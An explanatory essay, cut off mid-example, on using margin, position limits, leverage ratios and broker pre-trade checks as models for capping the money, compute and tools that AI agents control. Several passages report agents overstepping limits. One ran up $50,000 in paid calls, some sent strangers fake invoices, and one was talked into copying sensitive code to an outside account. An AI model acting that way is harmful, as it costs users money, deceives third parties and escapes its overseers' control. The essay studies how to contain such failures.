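# Margin, position limits and leverage ratios as models for capping what AI agents control

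## The question and the ideas it borrows from finance

Margin, position limits and leverage ratios are rules that restrict how much a trader or a bank may control. Margin rules require a trader to hand over collateral that grows with the trader's bets. A position limit caps how much of one contract a trader may hold. A leverage ratio requires a bank's owners to fund a minimum share of everything the bank holds. Exchanges and bank supervisors developed these rules over decades, often after somebody had lost more than they could pay. AI agents can spend money and run code without anyone approving each step. The problem this poses seems similar, and some researchers and companies want to limit agents in similar ways.

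Polsia, a company that launched in December 2025, illustrates the problem. It has one founder, Ben Broca, and no employees. Customers pay $49 a month for AI agents to run a business for each of them. The agents run all the businesses in parallel, sending email, buying advertising from Meta, working on rented web servers and taking payments through Stripe. Broca gave the details in Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*. Some readers disbelieved the revenue figure in the title, but at $49 a month per customer, even a tenth of it would probably mean hundreds of businesses and one person to watch them. When a support email address stopped working, 20 payment disputes went unanswered and Stripe nearly flagged the company's account. Broca explained that "there was nobody to catch it". One commenter who tried the service wrote that within two minutes it had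 offered free products to influencers on the commenter's behalf, and that the off switch took too long to find.

Broca's remedy is more monitoring. Another would be to reduce what the agents can do until the available monitoring can cover it. The question is whether a rule can keep the money, compute (rented computing power) and tools under agents' control from growing faster than their overseers' ability to verify what the agents do.

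### Agents and exposure

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as making payments or running code, without a person approving each step. A system that drafts an invoice, sends it and chases the payment is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts the invoice for someone else to send is not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, uses nearly the same definition and opens with the case of Anthropic letting its AI model, Claude, run an office vending machine. Claude stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, though the losses stayed small because the business was small.

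Exposure is the most loss or damage that a position or an agent could plausibly cause before someone stops it. It depends on how fast the harm builds up and how long it takes to stop. One example is a financial-services company in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants. The company had an agent reconciling its accounting ledger. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent met a corrupted entry, a formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software and ran up about $50,000 in charges. At that rate of over four calls a second, a reviewer who took ten seconds over each would have seen about one in forty.

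*Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of an Amazon job that used Claude to match author records to product listings. The job cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget and went unnoticed for five months. If spending was even, it passed its budget in about sixteen days. Amazon spent money at roughly a hundredth of the ledger agent's rate, but its loss was 36 times larger.

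Exposure can also exceed what an agent holds. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they spent about $360 on real transactions. They also sent strangers $12,431 in fake invoices, which the experimenters voided, and running the models cost about $2,800, more than the agents' combined cash. A limit on cash would have captured little of this. Some harm has no obvious price. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an outside account, using only permissions it already had.

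A resource cap is an enforced ceiling on the money, compute or tools that an agent or group of agents may use. Churchill, whose company runs its own fleet of agents, wants software to check the ceiling before each paid action, because a billing dashboard only shows money already spent. At the ledger agent's average rate of spending, a $5,000 ceiling would have stopped it in about six minutes. The ceiling would have done less to protect the live transactions that the agent disrupted, because the agent could write directly to the billing databases from the start. Only a cap on tools would have blocked that access. Many companies lack even a spending cap. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey data from the news site VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises could not stop such spending in real time.

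Installing a ceiling is fairly simple. Deciding how high it should be is harder, and this is where the financial rules might help.

### Collateral, capital, leverage and clearing houses

Collateral is property, usually cash or government bonds, that one party to a deal gives the other, who may keep it if the first fails to pay. Pawnshops require it, and so do futures markets, where people agree today on the price of something they will exchange later. Suppose a trader agrees to buy wheat from a farmer in three months for $1,000. If the price falls, the trader owes more than the wheat is worth and may not have the money.

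In many markets the farmer doesn't have to worry about this, because a clearing house stands between the two. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, guarantees the trade and collects collateral from each side. If the trader defaults, the clearing house still owes the farmer, and it has to sell the trader's half of the contract at whatever price it can get. Suppose that takes two days, during which the price could plausibly fall 4%. The clearing house's exposure is then $40 rather than $1,000, so it asks the trader for roughly $40 in advance. This collateral is the trader's initial margin. Gains and losses already made are paid separately, usually every day, so that they do not build up.

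Capital does a similar job inside a bank. It is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to the owners, made up of the money shareholders put in and the profits the bank kept. The bank has lent or invested this money along with the rest of its funding, so it is not cash sitting in a vault. Capital serves as a buffer because the bank does not have to repay it.

Leverage means controlling more assets than one's own money would buy. A bank might have 100 in assets, with 95 supplied by depositors and lenders and 5 by its owners. If the assets fall 3% to 97, the bank can still repay the 95, and the owners have 2 left. A 5% fall wipes out the owners' stake, and the depositors and lenders, or whoever rescues them, bear any further loss. If the owners had supplied 10, it would have taken a 10% fall to wipe out their stake.

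Margin and the leverage ratio both require whoever wants to control more to put up more to absorb losses. A trader who doubles a position must post about twice the collateral, and a bank whose assets grow from 100 to 200 must raise its capital from 5 to 10 to keep the same ratio. Position limits fit this pattern less well, because a trader cannot get a higher limit by posting more money. A large enough holding can distort a market or be impossible to sell without crashing the price, and a bigger market would fix that, but more money from the trader would not. Loosely, all three rules require something that absorbs or limits losses to grow with what someone controls. The calculations differ a good deal, and the leverage ratio deliberately ignores how risky each asset is.

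### Paying for a loss and catching one

For agents, checking capacity would have to grow. Verified oversight capacity is the amount of agent activity that reviewers and monitoring tools can check in a given time at a tested error rate. The oversight ratio is this capacity divided by the amount of checking the agents' activity requires. If a firm's agents take 4,000 actions a day that need a check, and its staff and tools can check 1,000, the ratio is 0.25. A rule modelled on bank leverage would require the firm to either add checking or take resources away from its agents.

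Oversight is an imperfect analogue of capital because capital pays for losses, whereas oversight detects and stops them. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of any loss, even one that nobody saw coming. A bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of assets therefore survives a 3% fall in their value, whether the cause is fraud, a recession or a typing error. Oversight stops only the errors that the reviewer recognises, and a reviewer who is good at checking invoices may be no use at checking code.

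Proportional growth also affects banks and agent oversight differently. Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the checks catch nine harmful actions in ten. One gets through each day. If the firm doubles both its agents and its checkers, the oversight ratio stays the same, but two harmful actions now get through, and each does its full damage. A bank that doubles both its assets and its capital can still cover a 5% fall in full. So a fixed oversight ratio would at best hold the rate of uncaught errors steady. It would not limit the total loss, and someone would still have to pay for it. Caps on what a single agent can spend or access would limit the damage from each miss, which is one reason to think an oversight ratio would not be enough on its own.

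Capital is also supposed to make owners careful, because they take the first losses. With agents, the company that runs them may not bear those losses. The newsletter The Next New Thing reports that Polsia's customers own the businesses on the platform and pay for any advertising its agents run. Broca told Indie Hackers that Polsia takes 20% of all economic activity, including advertising spending. On those terms, the customer loses money on wasted advertising while the platform earns a fee from it, at least until the customer leaves.

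Still, finance relies on detection more than the contrast so far suggests. A clearing house revalues every position against market prices at least daily and closes out a trader who cannot pay. The collateral in the wheat example only has to cover two days of price moves because somebody notices the default at once. Quick detection therefore replaces part of a buffer, and Amazon's five months are an example of the harm slow detection can allow. But a clearing house can calculate its losses from market prices, while a firm has no such daily measure of how much its agents have got wrong. People and monitoring tools have to work that out from the agents' actions, and they make mistakes too. The analogy probably depends more on how well they do this than on any detail of the financial rules.

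### Why approving every action is unlikely to work

This matters mainly because a person may not be able to approve each action before it takes effect, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to count on a person being involved in everything agents do.

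Breeden was making a forecast, and she acknowledged that finance still made limited use of agents. Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Shoppers mostly took recommendations from agents and made the purchase themselves. Breeden said this could change quickly, with technology firms, payment systems and merchants already working to automate the purchase. In trading, the worry was that many agents would react to the same trigger in the same way and make a bad day in the market worse. Supervisors would then have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models competently.

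Breeden suggested guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such guardrails would stop losses but not pay for them. The speech did not propose tying what agents control to how much anyone can check, but its passage on cyberattacks did touch on how buffers differ. When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance protects its customers, and certain lenders take losses so that the largest banks can keep running. Money alone would not restart payments at a bank whose computers have failed, so for that case Breeden suggested a second institution that could take over the bank's basic functions, a separate back-up system, or the means to rebuild core systems quickly from nothing.

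Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar doubt on legal grounds. They find the AI Act's oversight duties a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people, and argue that intermittent monitoring leaves regulators without the tools to step in when an agent goes wrong.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Finance has long records with real money at stake, but almost none of those records concern AI agents. Research on agents is more directly relevant, though most of it is very recent and small in scale.

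Financial rulebooks specify exactly how to calculate what a margin or leverage rule requires of a trader or bank, but they don't show whether the rule helps. Proposals to apply these rules to AI show which parts their designers expect to work there, but an untested proposal counts only as an argument. For the oversight ratio, experiments on reviewers and monitoring tools matter most because they can measure how much a person or program can review and how much they miss, though only for the tasks in the experiment.

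Market data from crises show what happens when many firms hit their limits at once, which no small trial of agents can reproduce. Enforcement cases and official investigations show how traders got round limits, and how some limits failed even though everyone complied. They are a poor guide to how often either happens, because they don't record evasions that nobody caught or crashes that a limit prevented. Trials of agents under real caps come closest to a direct test. Bottleneck Labs ran seven agents for three days and showed that a cash limit can miss most of the exposure, but a trial of that size cannot show how thousands of agents would behave under a cap for a year.

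## How margin, position limits and leverage ratios are calculated

The wheat example assumed that a price could plausibly fall 4% in two days. A clearing house has to estimate that figure for every contract it guarantees, and the estimate largely determines how much a trader can control with a given sum of money. Banks make similar estimates when they work out how much capital they need. Position limits are mostly based on the number of contracts rather than on such estimates.

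### Variation margin and initial margin

Variation margin is the regular payment that settles gains and losses already made. It is the simpler margin to calculate because it needs only a current price. A trader who holds $100 million of a stock-index future owes $1 million if the index falls 1% in a day. Clearing houses can also demand these payments during the day. They did so on a large scale in March 2020, according to the *Review of margining practices* (2022) by the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO, which set global standards for banks, payment systems and securities markets.

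To set initial margin, a clearing house forecasts how far the price could move while it sells a defaulter's position, an interval called the close-out period. EU rules set the assumed period at two days for most exchange-traded contracts and five for privately negotiated derivatives, which are usually harder to sell. The clearing house also chooses a confidence level, the share of possible outcomes that the margin should cover. The international principles of 2012 require at least 99%, so even with perfect estimates the margin could fall short about one time in a hundred.

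A simplified formula combines these choices:

Initial margin = position × daily volatility × quantile × √(close-out days)

Daily volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes, which measures how far the price typically moves in a day. The quantile turns the confidence level into a number of standard deviations. If price changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a loss bigger than 2.33 standard deviations happens 1% of the time. The square root is there because daily moves partly cancel out, so two days carry about 1.41 times the risk of one day rather than twice the risk. For a $100 million position with daily volatility of 1% and a two-day close-out:

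$100 million × 0.01 × 2.33 × 1.41 ≈ $3.3 million

The trader therefore controls about 30 times the collateral. With a five-day close-out, the margin would be $5.2 million. If volatility doubled, the margin would double too, which is why margin calls rise in a crisis.

Some traders deal directly, without a clearing house. International standards require them to collect initial margin from each other if both belong to groups with more than €8 billion of such contracts. The threshold started far higher and reached this level in September 2022. With the standard close-out period of ten days, and otherwise the same assumptions, the $100 million position would need $7.4 million of margin. The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO say that margin on these trades is generally higher because the risk may be higher, and that the rules are also meant to encourage traders to use clearing houses.

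The weakest part of the formula is the assumption that price changes follow a normal distribution. Under the assumptions above, a two-day fall of 5% should happen about once in 5,000 two-day periods, or once in 40 years. US share prices, whose long-run daily volatility is not far above 1%, have fallen that much many times since 2008. Many clearing houses therefore use records of past price changes instead. Even then, a 99% confidence level doesn't show how large the losses could be in the other 1% of cases.

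A clearing house can easily test the estimate by comparing each day's actual loss with the margin it would have held, a procedure called backtesting. If a one-day margin covers 99% of outcomes, losses should exceed it on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and ten such days would suggest that the model is wrong.

The formula also assumes that the clearing house can sell the position in two days without moving the price, which may be false for a very large position. Clearing houses therefore set a core margin for ordinary price moves and charge add-ons for other risks, such as concentration. Suppose the market could absorb only $20 million of the contract a day. Selling $100 million would take five days, and a crude add-on would be the difference between the five-day and two-day margins, about $1.9 million. A trader with a large position relative to the market would then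 post more margin per dollar of position than a trader with a small one.

### What happens when the margin runs out

Suppose the trader defaults and the position loses $5 million before the clearing house can sell it. The initial margin covers $3.3 million, which leaves $1.7 million for somebody else to pay. Most clearing houses use their resources in roughly this order (the amounts after the first are invented):

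1. The defaulter's initial margin pays $3.3 million.
2. The defaulter's share of the default fund, a pool that all members pay into beforehand, covers $0.5 million.
3. The clearing house puts in $0.2 million of its own capital.
4. The other members' shares of the default fund cover the last $1 million.

If the default fund runs out as well, the clearing house can usually demand more cash from its surviving members. As a last resort, it can cut the payments it owes to traders with gains, or cancel contracts. The 2012 principles require a clearing house to hold enough in advance to survive the default of its largest member in extreme but plausible conditions. Clearing houses that have especially complex business, or are important in several countries, must hold enough to survive the default of their two largest members.

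This order gives the clearing house a reason to set margins high enough, because it loses its own money before it touches the surviving members' contributions. The members have a reason to watch the clearing house, because they pay next. Polsia, by contrast, bears none of its customers' advertising losses.

### Position limits

A position limit doesn't require a volatility forecast because it mainly guards against one trader controlling the price at delivery. Most futures traders close their contracts before they expire, and those who don't must deliver the commodity or take delivery of it. If one trader has bought more oil than the sellers can bring to the delivery point, the sellers have to buy back their contracts at whatever price that trader demands.

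The main US rule is *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), issued by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator. It covers contracts on 25 commodities, including wheat, crude oil and gold. It applies most strictly in the spot month, the last stretch of trading before delivery, which can be as short as a few days. For each commodity, the CFTC set a limit on the number of contracts at or below 25% of deliverable supply, roughly the amount that sellers could get to the delivery points in time. Exchanges estimate the supply and the CFTC verifies their estimates. If the deliverable supply could fulfil 10,000 contracts, the limit could be at most 2,500.

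The limit for crude oil tightens as delivery approaches. The table in FindLaw's *Speculative Position Limit Levels* gives 6,000 contracts three business days before trading ends, then 5,000, then 4,000. Each contract is for 1,000 barrels, so a trader at the first limit must cut their position by two million barrels in two days.

Earlier in a contract's life, federal limits apply only to nine farm commodities, and they depend on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. The limit is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts plus 2.5% of the rest. With 400,000 contracts outstanding:

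(10% × 50,000) + (2.5% × 350,000) = 13,750 contracts

That is 3.4% of the market, whereas a trader could hold 10% of a market of 50,000 contracts. The limit grows more slowly than the market.

The rule counts a trader's net position, meaning contracts to buy minus contracts to sell. In the spot month, however, it counts contracts that end in physical delivery separately from those that settle in cash, so a trader cannot offset one with the other. Otherwise, a trader could buy up the deliverable oil and claim that an opposite cash-settled position offset the purchase.

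The rule is much looser for natural gas. The limit is 2,000 contracts, but for cash-settled contracts it applies separately to each exchange. Three exchanges listed them when the CFTC wrote the rule, and swaps (contracts that two parties negotiate directly) have their own limit of 2,000. With another 2,000 physically settled contracts, a trader can hold 10,000 in total, five times the stated limit. A trader who holds no physically settled contracts in the spot month may hold up to 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange and another 10,000 in swaps. This makes some sense, because a trader with no claim on the gas can't corner it. But the total a trader may control depends as much on how the rule divides the market as on the limit it sets for each part.

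For the other 24 commodities, the rule covers a swap only if its important terms are identical to those of a listed futures contract. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a set of slides from a futures-industry trade group, describes a dispute over what that means. In 2022 most of the industry thought that a cash-settled swap could not be equivalent to a futures contract that ends in delivery, while CFTC staff informally took a wider view. FIA and another trade group asked the CFTC for a ruling that December. As of March 2026 they had not received one, and each firm had to decide for itself which swaps to count.

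### Who counts as one trader

Aggregation rules treat linked accounts as one holder, so that a trader can't avoid a limit by opening more accounts. The rules are in eCFR's *Limits on Positions*, the US government's online copy of the regulation. A person must add together the positions in every account they control or in which they own a stake of 10% or more. Two people who act under an express or implied agreement count as one. Anyone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must combine those as well. CME Group's *Position Limits*, guidance from a large exchange operator, applies the same ownership and control tests to the exchange's softer accountability levels.

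A parent company does not have to add a subsidiary's positions to its own if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions. They must use separately developed trading systems, work from separate locations, and have different employees controlling their trading. Their risk-management software must not show one firm's trades to the other's traders. FIA notes that since 2017 the CFTC has let companies claim this exemption without filing a notice, unless the CFTC or an exchange asks for one. In practice, the CFTC often accepts a company's claim of independence until it has a reason to check.

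These tests would be hard to apply to AI agents. A thousand agents working for a thousand customers might have separate accounts and owners, but if they all run on the same model, they do not use separately developed systems, and their strategies could easily be almost identical. Breeden's worry about many agents reacting to the same trigger applies to this situation. However, treating every customer of a popular model as one trader would make them all share a single tiny allowance. The futures rule avoids that problem by asking whether one person owns or controls the accounts, but with agents it may not be obvious who that person is.

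### Hedging exemptions and accountability levels

The federal limits apply to speculation. A grain company with 20 million bushels of wheat in storage can protect itself against a fall in price by selling 4,000 wheat futures of 5,000 bushels each, because it would gain on the futures roughly what it lost on the grain. A cap that forced it to sell fewer would leave it with more risk.

The eCFR text calls this a bona fide hedge. The futures position must stand in for a transaction in the physical commodity and be an economically appropriate way for a business to reduce its price risk. That risk must come from something the business owns, owes or provides, or expects to. The regulation lists common types of hedge that qualify, and for other types a company generally has to apply before it goes over the limit. If its needs rose suddenly, it can apply up to five business days afterwards. The company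 must keep records of its physical business, and exchanges that grant exemptions from their own limits on these commodities must make holders reapply at least once a year. Anyone who deliberately uses the exemption to evade the limit loses the exemption.

Because of exemptions, counting contracts isn't always enough to tell whether a trader has broken a position limit. Two traders can each hold 4,000 of the same contract, one legally and the other illegally, and differ only in what else they own and why they trade. Somebody at the exchange or the CFTC has to read the exemption application and judge it.

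FIA stresses that a trader who exceeds the limit without an exemption has broken the rule, even by accident. In September 2025 one exchange fined a trading firm $20,000 and took back $6,729 in profit because the firm had exceeded its exemption within a single day. Because accidental breaches count, companies have a strong reason to install their own alarms below the limit.

Exchanges also set position accountability levels, which are less strict than limits. A trader may exceed one, but by doing so agrees to explain the position, stop adding to it or reduce it if the exchange asks. For the 16 commodities that came under federal limits in 2021, exchanges can use accountability levels instead of fixed limits outside the spot month. This seems reasonable, because months before delivery a large position is probably harmless and the exchange has time to ask questions, which it doesn't have in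 the last few days.

An accountability level for agents might let a fleet spend up to a set amount, then require the owner to explain before the fleet spends more. This would focus scarce human attention on unusual cases, but it would depend on someone being available to ask for the explanation and on the agents waiting for the answer.

### The leverage ratio

The Basel Committee's standards for banks define the leverage ratio as follows:

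Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure, with a minimum of 3%

Tier 1 capital is mostly the owners' stake, plus certain bonds that absorb losses while the bank is still operating. Total exposure starts with everything on the bank's balance sheet, with no adjustment for risk. The bank then adds its exposure from derivatives, from lending or borrowing securities, and from off-balance-sheet activity, which is business that exposes the bank to risk but does not appear on its balance sheet.

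Suppose a company has an unused $100 million credit line at a bank. The bank has not made a loan yet, so nothing appears on its balance sheet, but the company is most likely to borrow when it is running out of money. The Basel standard converts such promises into exposure by multiplying them by a fixed percentage. Most commitments to lend count at 40%, so this line adds $40 million. Lines that the bank can cancel at any time without notice count at 10%. A guarantee of somebody else's debt counts at 100%, because the bank bears the same risk as if it had made the loan.

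These percentages are rough, but leaving the promises out would be the same as setting every percentage to zero. Limits on agents face the same problem, as the fake invoices in the Bottleneck Labs experiment showed. A conversion factor for an agent's power to sign contracts or send bills might be little better than a guess, but it would probably be more accurate than zero.

### Risk weights and the output floor

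The leverage ratio treats $100 of government bonds and $100 of loans to a struggling restaurant chain as the same exposure. A bank subject only to this rule could fill its balance sheet with the riskiest, highest-interest loans it could find without needing extra capital. The Basel standards therefore also include a risk-weighted ratio, which multiplies each asset by a risk weight and divides the bank's capital by the total. Typical weights are 0% for a government's bonds in its own currency, 30% for a mortgage with a reasonable down payment and 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating. Tier 1 capital must be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, and a 2.5% buffer raises this to 8.5%. A bank that falls below 8.5% faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

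Suppose a bank has $300 billion of government bonds, $400 billion of mortgages and $300 billion of company loans. It has also promised companies another $200 billion in credit lines, which convert to $80 billion. Its total exposure is therefore $1,080 billion. Its risk-weighted assets are:

(0% × 300) + (30% × 400) + (100% × 300) + (100% × 80) = $500 billion

If the bank has $55 billion of Tier 1 capital, its leverage ratio is 5.1% and its risk-weighted ratio is 11%, so it passes both tests. If it then sells all its government bonds and lends the money to companies, its leverage ratio stays at 5.1%. But its risk-weighted assets rise to $800 billion, and its risk-weighted ratio drops to 6.9%, which is below 8.5%.

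The opposite failure happens when the risk weights are too low. Large banks can often get permission to estimate risk with their own models instead of using the standard weights. If this bank's models cut its risk-weighted assets from $500 billion to $300 billion, its ratio rises to 18.3%, although its loans and capital haven't changed. The models may well be right, but supervisors have reason to be suspicious because the bank built them and saves money when they produce low numbers.

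The Basel Committee's answer, part of the reforms it agreed in 2017, was the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The models can therefore reduce the total by 27.5% at most. For this bank the floor is 72.5% of $500 billion, or $362.5 billion, and its ratio falls back to 15.2%. The capital the bank needs depends on the rule:

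| Rule | Calculation | Tier 1 capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted, standard weights | 8.5% × $500 billion | $42.5 billion |
| Risk-weighted, bank's own models | 8.5% × $300 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Risk-weighted, own models with output floor | 8.5% × $362.5 billion | $30.8 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × $1,080 billion | $32.4 billion |

The leverage ratio protects against a weakness in the risk-weighted ratio. The bank has to satisfy every rule that applies to it, so the highest requirement determines how much capital it needs. The risk-weighted ratio sets that requirement if the bank uses the standard weights, but the leverage ratio sets it if the bank uses its own models, even with the output floor in place.

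### US leverage rules in 2026

American regulators weakened the leverage ratio for the largest banks from 1 April 2026. The minimum is still 3% of total exposure, as KPMG's *Enhanced supplementary leverage ratio final amendments* confirms. The largest banks must also hold a buffer, which used to be a flat 2% for their parent companies. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) reports that the new buffer is half of each bank's surcharge for global importance, calculated under Method 1. The buffer for their subsidiary banks is at most 1%.

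If the example bank is American and has a 2% surcharge, its risk-weighted requirement rises from 8.5% to 10.5%, or $52.5 billion, ignoring differences between US and Basel risk weights. The old leverage rule required 5% of $1,080 billion, or $54 billion, so the leverage ratio was stricter. The new rule requires 4%, or $43.2 billion, so the risk-weighted ratio is now stricter by $9.3 billion.

The regulators intended this switch. *Bulletin 2025-41* (2025), from the OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-based rules and says the change should reduce disincentives to low-risk, low-return business. When the leverage ratio is the stricter rule, an extra $100 of government bonds requires $5 of capital, the same as $100 of risky loans that pay far more interest, so a bank has little reason to hold the bonds. After the change, bonds with a risk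 weight of zero need no extra capital until the leverage ratio becomes the stricter rule again.

Early signs are that banks have responded. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 October that banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds. Bowman is responsible for the policy, so she is not a neutral judge of it. More bond-buying also shows only that the old rule had been discouraging it. It doesn't show whether banks can still absorb a large loss as well as before, and six months without a banking crisis is too short a time to tell.

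The risk-weighted rules were changing too. In March 2026, the agencies replaced their 2023 plan for adopting the latest Basel reforms with three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

An American bank with less than $10 billion in assets can opt for a single leverage ratio and skip the risk-weighted calculation if it does little trading and has limited off-balance-sheet activity. In exchange, it must meet a higher ratio. Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026) reports that regulators cut this ratio from 9% to 8% in April and gave banks that fall below it four quarters to recover instead of two. The new ratio is still twice what the example bank needs under its leverage rule.

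### Blocking orders before they reach the market

Margin and capital rules measure positions that already exist, so a machine can build a ruinous position between one measurement and the next. Share trading had this problem well before AI agents existed. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers' computers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks by the broker. Traders called this naked access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know the trades were happening.

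The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains the reasoning with an example. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The algorithm would be about 250 times faster than the ledger agent.

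Under the rule, a broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold or looks like a mistake. The faulty algorithm in the example places orders worth $6 million every second, so a threshold of $50 million would stop it in a little over eight seconds. Surveillance staff must also get immediate reports of completed trades. Each year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

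The broker must have direct and exclusive control over the checks. A customer who runs a trading algorithm generally can't also run the checks on it, and the broker can't rely on the customer's assurance that good checks exist. The SEC allowed an exception only where the customer is itself a registered broker and is better placed to apply a particular check. The equivalent for AI agents would be a spending cap that a payment company or cloud provider enforces and that neither the agent nor the person running it could raise alone.

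This is probably the closest financial precedent for capping AI agents. Orders come too fast for a person to approve each one, so under the rule a person chooses the threshold in advance and software enforces it. Churchill's proposal to check an agent's budget before each paid action works the same way.

The rule does not specify how high the threshold should be. Brokers choose their own, but regulators do not accept one that is far too high. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that polices American brokers, lists failures FINRA has found. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their type of business or kept no record of why they had chosen them. Others had no adequate procedures for raising a limit during the day or ensuring that a temporary increase ended. Some ran several separate control systems without considering the total across them. The rule was already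 in force when Knight Capital's trading disaster happened in 2012.

### Precise limits and blunt ones

Initial margin and the risk-weighted ratio are based on an estimate of risk. Position limits, the leverage ratio and a broker's dollar threshold mostly aren't, though someone still has to decide what counts toward each. Anyone designing limits for AI agents would also have to choose between these two approaches.

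The argument for tying requirements to risk is that they are then strictest where the danger is greatest. A trader posts less margin in a calm market than in a volatile one, and a bank needs less capital to hold government bonds than to lend to casinos. Greg Baer, president of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, made this argument when he welcomed the American changes. FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* quotes him welcoming the end of a "risk-insensitive leverage ratio" as the main constraint. Large banks benefit from the change, but he has a point, because a rule that requires the same capital for safe and risky assets gives banks a reason to prefer the risky ones.

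An estimate of risk can be wrong, and the people who supply it often gain when it is too low. The $3.3 million margin depends on volatility staying near 1%, and the example bank's 18.3% ratio depends on models that the bank built. Firms also learn to shift their business toward risks that a model overlooks. A leverage ratio is less vulnerable to these problems. It doesn't depend on predictions about which loans will fail, so it still works when everyone's predictions are wrong.

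Finance mostly combines limits based on risk estimates with limits that don't rely on them. The risk-weighted ratio is meant to be the main constraint on banks, with the leverage ratio as a backstop in case the weights are wrong. Banks can use their own models, but the output floor limits how much this can lower their capital requirements. Clearing houses add concentration charges to margin based on volatility estimates, and exchanges set position limits in addition to margin. Combining the two kinds of limit makes the rules complicated, and the American changes show that regulators still disagree over which kind should be stricter.

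Rules for agents should probably favour blunt limits, at least for now, because a limit such as a dollar cap doesn't require anyone to estimate how risky each action is. A risk-sensitive rule might count a bank transfer as ten times as dangerous as an email and require ten times as much checking. Someone would have to estimate that ratio, and a company that wanted to run more agents would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower one. A clearing house can test its estimates against new prices every trading day. Serious agent failures are rarer and much less alike, so a bad estimate could go unnoticed for a long time.

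Blunt limits on agents would also have drawbacks. A $5,000 cap treats $5,000 of routine advertising the same as a $5,000 payment to a stranger, and a company under a tight cap might save its budget for whatever pays best, just as banks under a tight leverage ratio preferred riskier loans. A dollar cap also wouldn't stop an agent from leaking code, which involves no spending. One compromise, modeled on the output floor, would let companies use their own estimates of how much checking each kind of action needs. The total could not fall below a fixed share of what a standard schedule required, and someone would still have to write that schedule.

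## Proposals to apply these rules to AI agents

Nobody has yet written a standard schedule of how much checking each kind of agent activity needs, but several researchers have drafted parts of one. Others have worked out how collateral, insurance or spending caps might apply to agents. Most of this work dates from 2026, and its evidence comes from worked examples and simulations with invented numbers.

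### Bank capital rules for AI labs

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Pranav Mehta, 2026) makes the proposal closest to bank regulation, adapting the Basel rules to AI systems that labs use internally for research and production. Labs often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most regulation applies only at release. Under the proposal, a lab would calculate three numbers for each model, and worse numbers would bring tighter controls.

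Effective Compute-at-Risk is a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. A model gets 1 for autonomy if it is as free to act as the most agentic system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model. A sealed-off model would score almost nothing on reach, and therefore overall. Since a lab could quickly connect such a model to other systems, Mehta sets a small minimum reach score for the most capable models.

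Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how long people have spent attacking the model to find its faults. Each tester's hours are multiplied by a score for independence from the lab and another for access. Full access to the model's internals scores 1.0, and access to only the public interface scores 0.2. The Alignment Robustness Score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

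Mehta works through an invented example, a research agent that about 400 of a lab's staff use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach because only staff use it, though it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the lab's products. The best estimate is therefore:

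3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

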